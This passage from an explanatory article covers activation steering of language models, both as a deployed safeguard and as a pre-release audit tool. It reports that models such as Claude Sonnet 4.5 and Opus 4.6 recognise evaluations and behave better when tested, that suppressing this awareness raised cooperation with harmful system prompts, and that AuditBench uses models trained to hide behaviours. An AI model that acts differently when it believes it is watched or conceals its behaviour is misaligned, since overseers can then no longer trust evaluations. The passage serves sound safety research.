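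All three methods kept the target trait high throughout. Fixed steering produced the most repetition and StMP the least. In the supportive conversations, coherence under fixed steering also fell over the ten turns, which a one-turn test would not have detected. Five or ten turns with a simulated user are still a fairly easy test, since real users can go on for much longer and may keep trying to push the model away from the target trait.

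### Whether a prompt would do

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts for the less resource-intensive tests and 50 for the rest. They ran the adjustable methods at several strengths, because a method can look safer just because it has less effect on its target. On both models, every activation steering method that made the model express the target more strongly than prompting did also had larger side effects overall. On Gemma-2-9B, for instance, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12 on the rescaled measures.

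An earlier benchmark, AxBench, would have favoured steering here, because A-PSR beats prompting on its combined score for the target concept, relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and A-PSR no longer beat prompting once these counted too. The result depends partly on weighting the side effects equally, and the two models are fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters. The team also chose each method's main strength on the same English prompts it used for evaluation, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. Still, an operator should have a specific reason for steering when a prompt would achieve the same target effect.

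An untrusted system prompt would be such a reason. In the experiments by Herbster and colleagues, the attack was in the prompt, and steering worked against it from inside the model. A fair comparison for that setting would include a protective instruction placed after the malicious one, and a model fine-tuned to resist such prompts. Herbster and colleagues think their steering did better than earlier studies suggested because of better training data and a careful choice of layer. If so, the comparison has to be repeated for each vector, because results for steering in general are weak evidence about a well-made one.

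### After release

Even a large test can miss rare failures that only monitoring can find. If 1,000 test conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

An operator can have people review a random sample of steered conversations and keep a small unsteered group for comparison. The unsteered group helps separate the effects of steering from changes in what users ask. For gated methods, the operator can also record how often the gate activates, since a sudden rise may mean that ordinary requests are now triggering it. If something goes wrong, the operator can turn the vector off at once, but should check beforehand that the unsteered model is safe to fall back on.

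A steered model needs to be tested again after every update, because the side effects might differ from those measured on the original model. An old vector may still work. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B and used it on a copy fine-tuned on risky financial data. The fine-tuning had lowered the score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the original model's score.

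### Steering as an audit tool

Developers also steer models before release to find problems, without intending to steer the released version. This has become part of Anthropic's testing because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the company found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during training, and that sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations became active more often. Researchers then used steering to suppress these features.

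According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, from the news site Transformer, the steered model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

Anthropic ran similar tests for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026). In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts, and gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in ordinary tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. In the second case, steering disabled a protection that would also work in real use. Checking whether the same features also become active when real users make harmful requests would be one way to tell these explanations apart.

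The published accounts describe comparisons with the unsteered model and with earlier models. These comparisons can't show that suppressing awareness of the test caused the misbehaviour without also testing unrelated vectors that disturb the model equally. But unrelated vectors may have effects of their own. A second-hand account on gentic.news describes a replication on the open-weight model GLM-5 that raises doubts about treating such vectors as neutral controls.

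An audit also has to show that the vector suppressed its intended target. Thezvi notes that steering reduced how often Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested, but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. Good behaviour from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the model may still have detected the test.

An audit tool can be useful even if it often fails or damages the model's other abilities, as long as investigators can confirm its findings some other way. On AuditBench, a benchmark of models trained to hide a particular behaviour, investigators identified the behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases when they could use the honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues, compared with about 40% on the same models with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. The true behaviour is known in this benchmark, so the steered model's output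 can be checked against it. In a real audit, investigators would need to reproduce the behaviour without steering or find evidence of it in the training data.

A deployed safeguard affects every conversation, usually with no investigator to check the answers, so it needs evidence about side effects, attacks and prolonged use that an audit tool doesn't. In a game where two players win by deceiving the rest, steering those two towards honesty with the same vector raised the other side's win rate from 49% to as much as 95%. A vector strong enough to override an assigned role is useful to an auditor, but in a deployed assistant it could also override a legitimate instruction to keep a customer's details confidential. An honesty benchmark alone wouldn't detect that.
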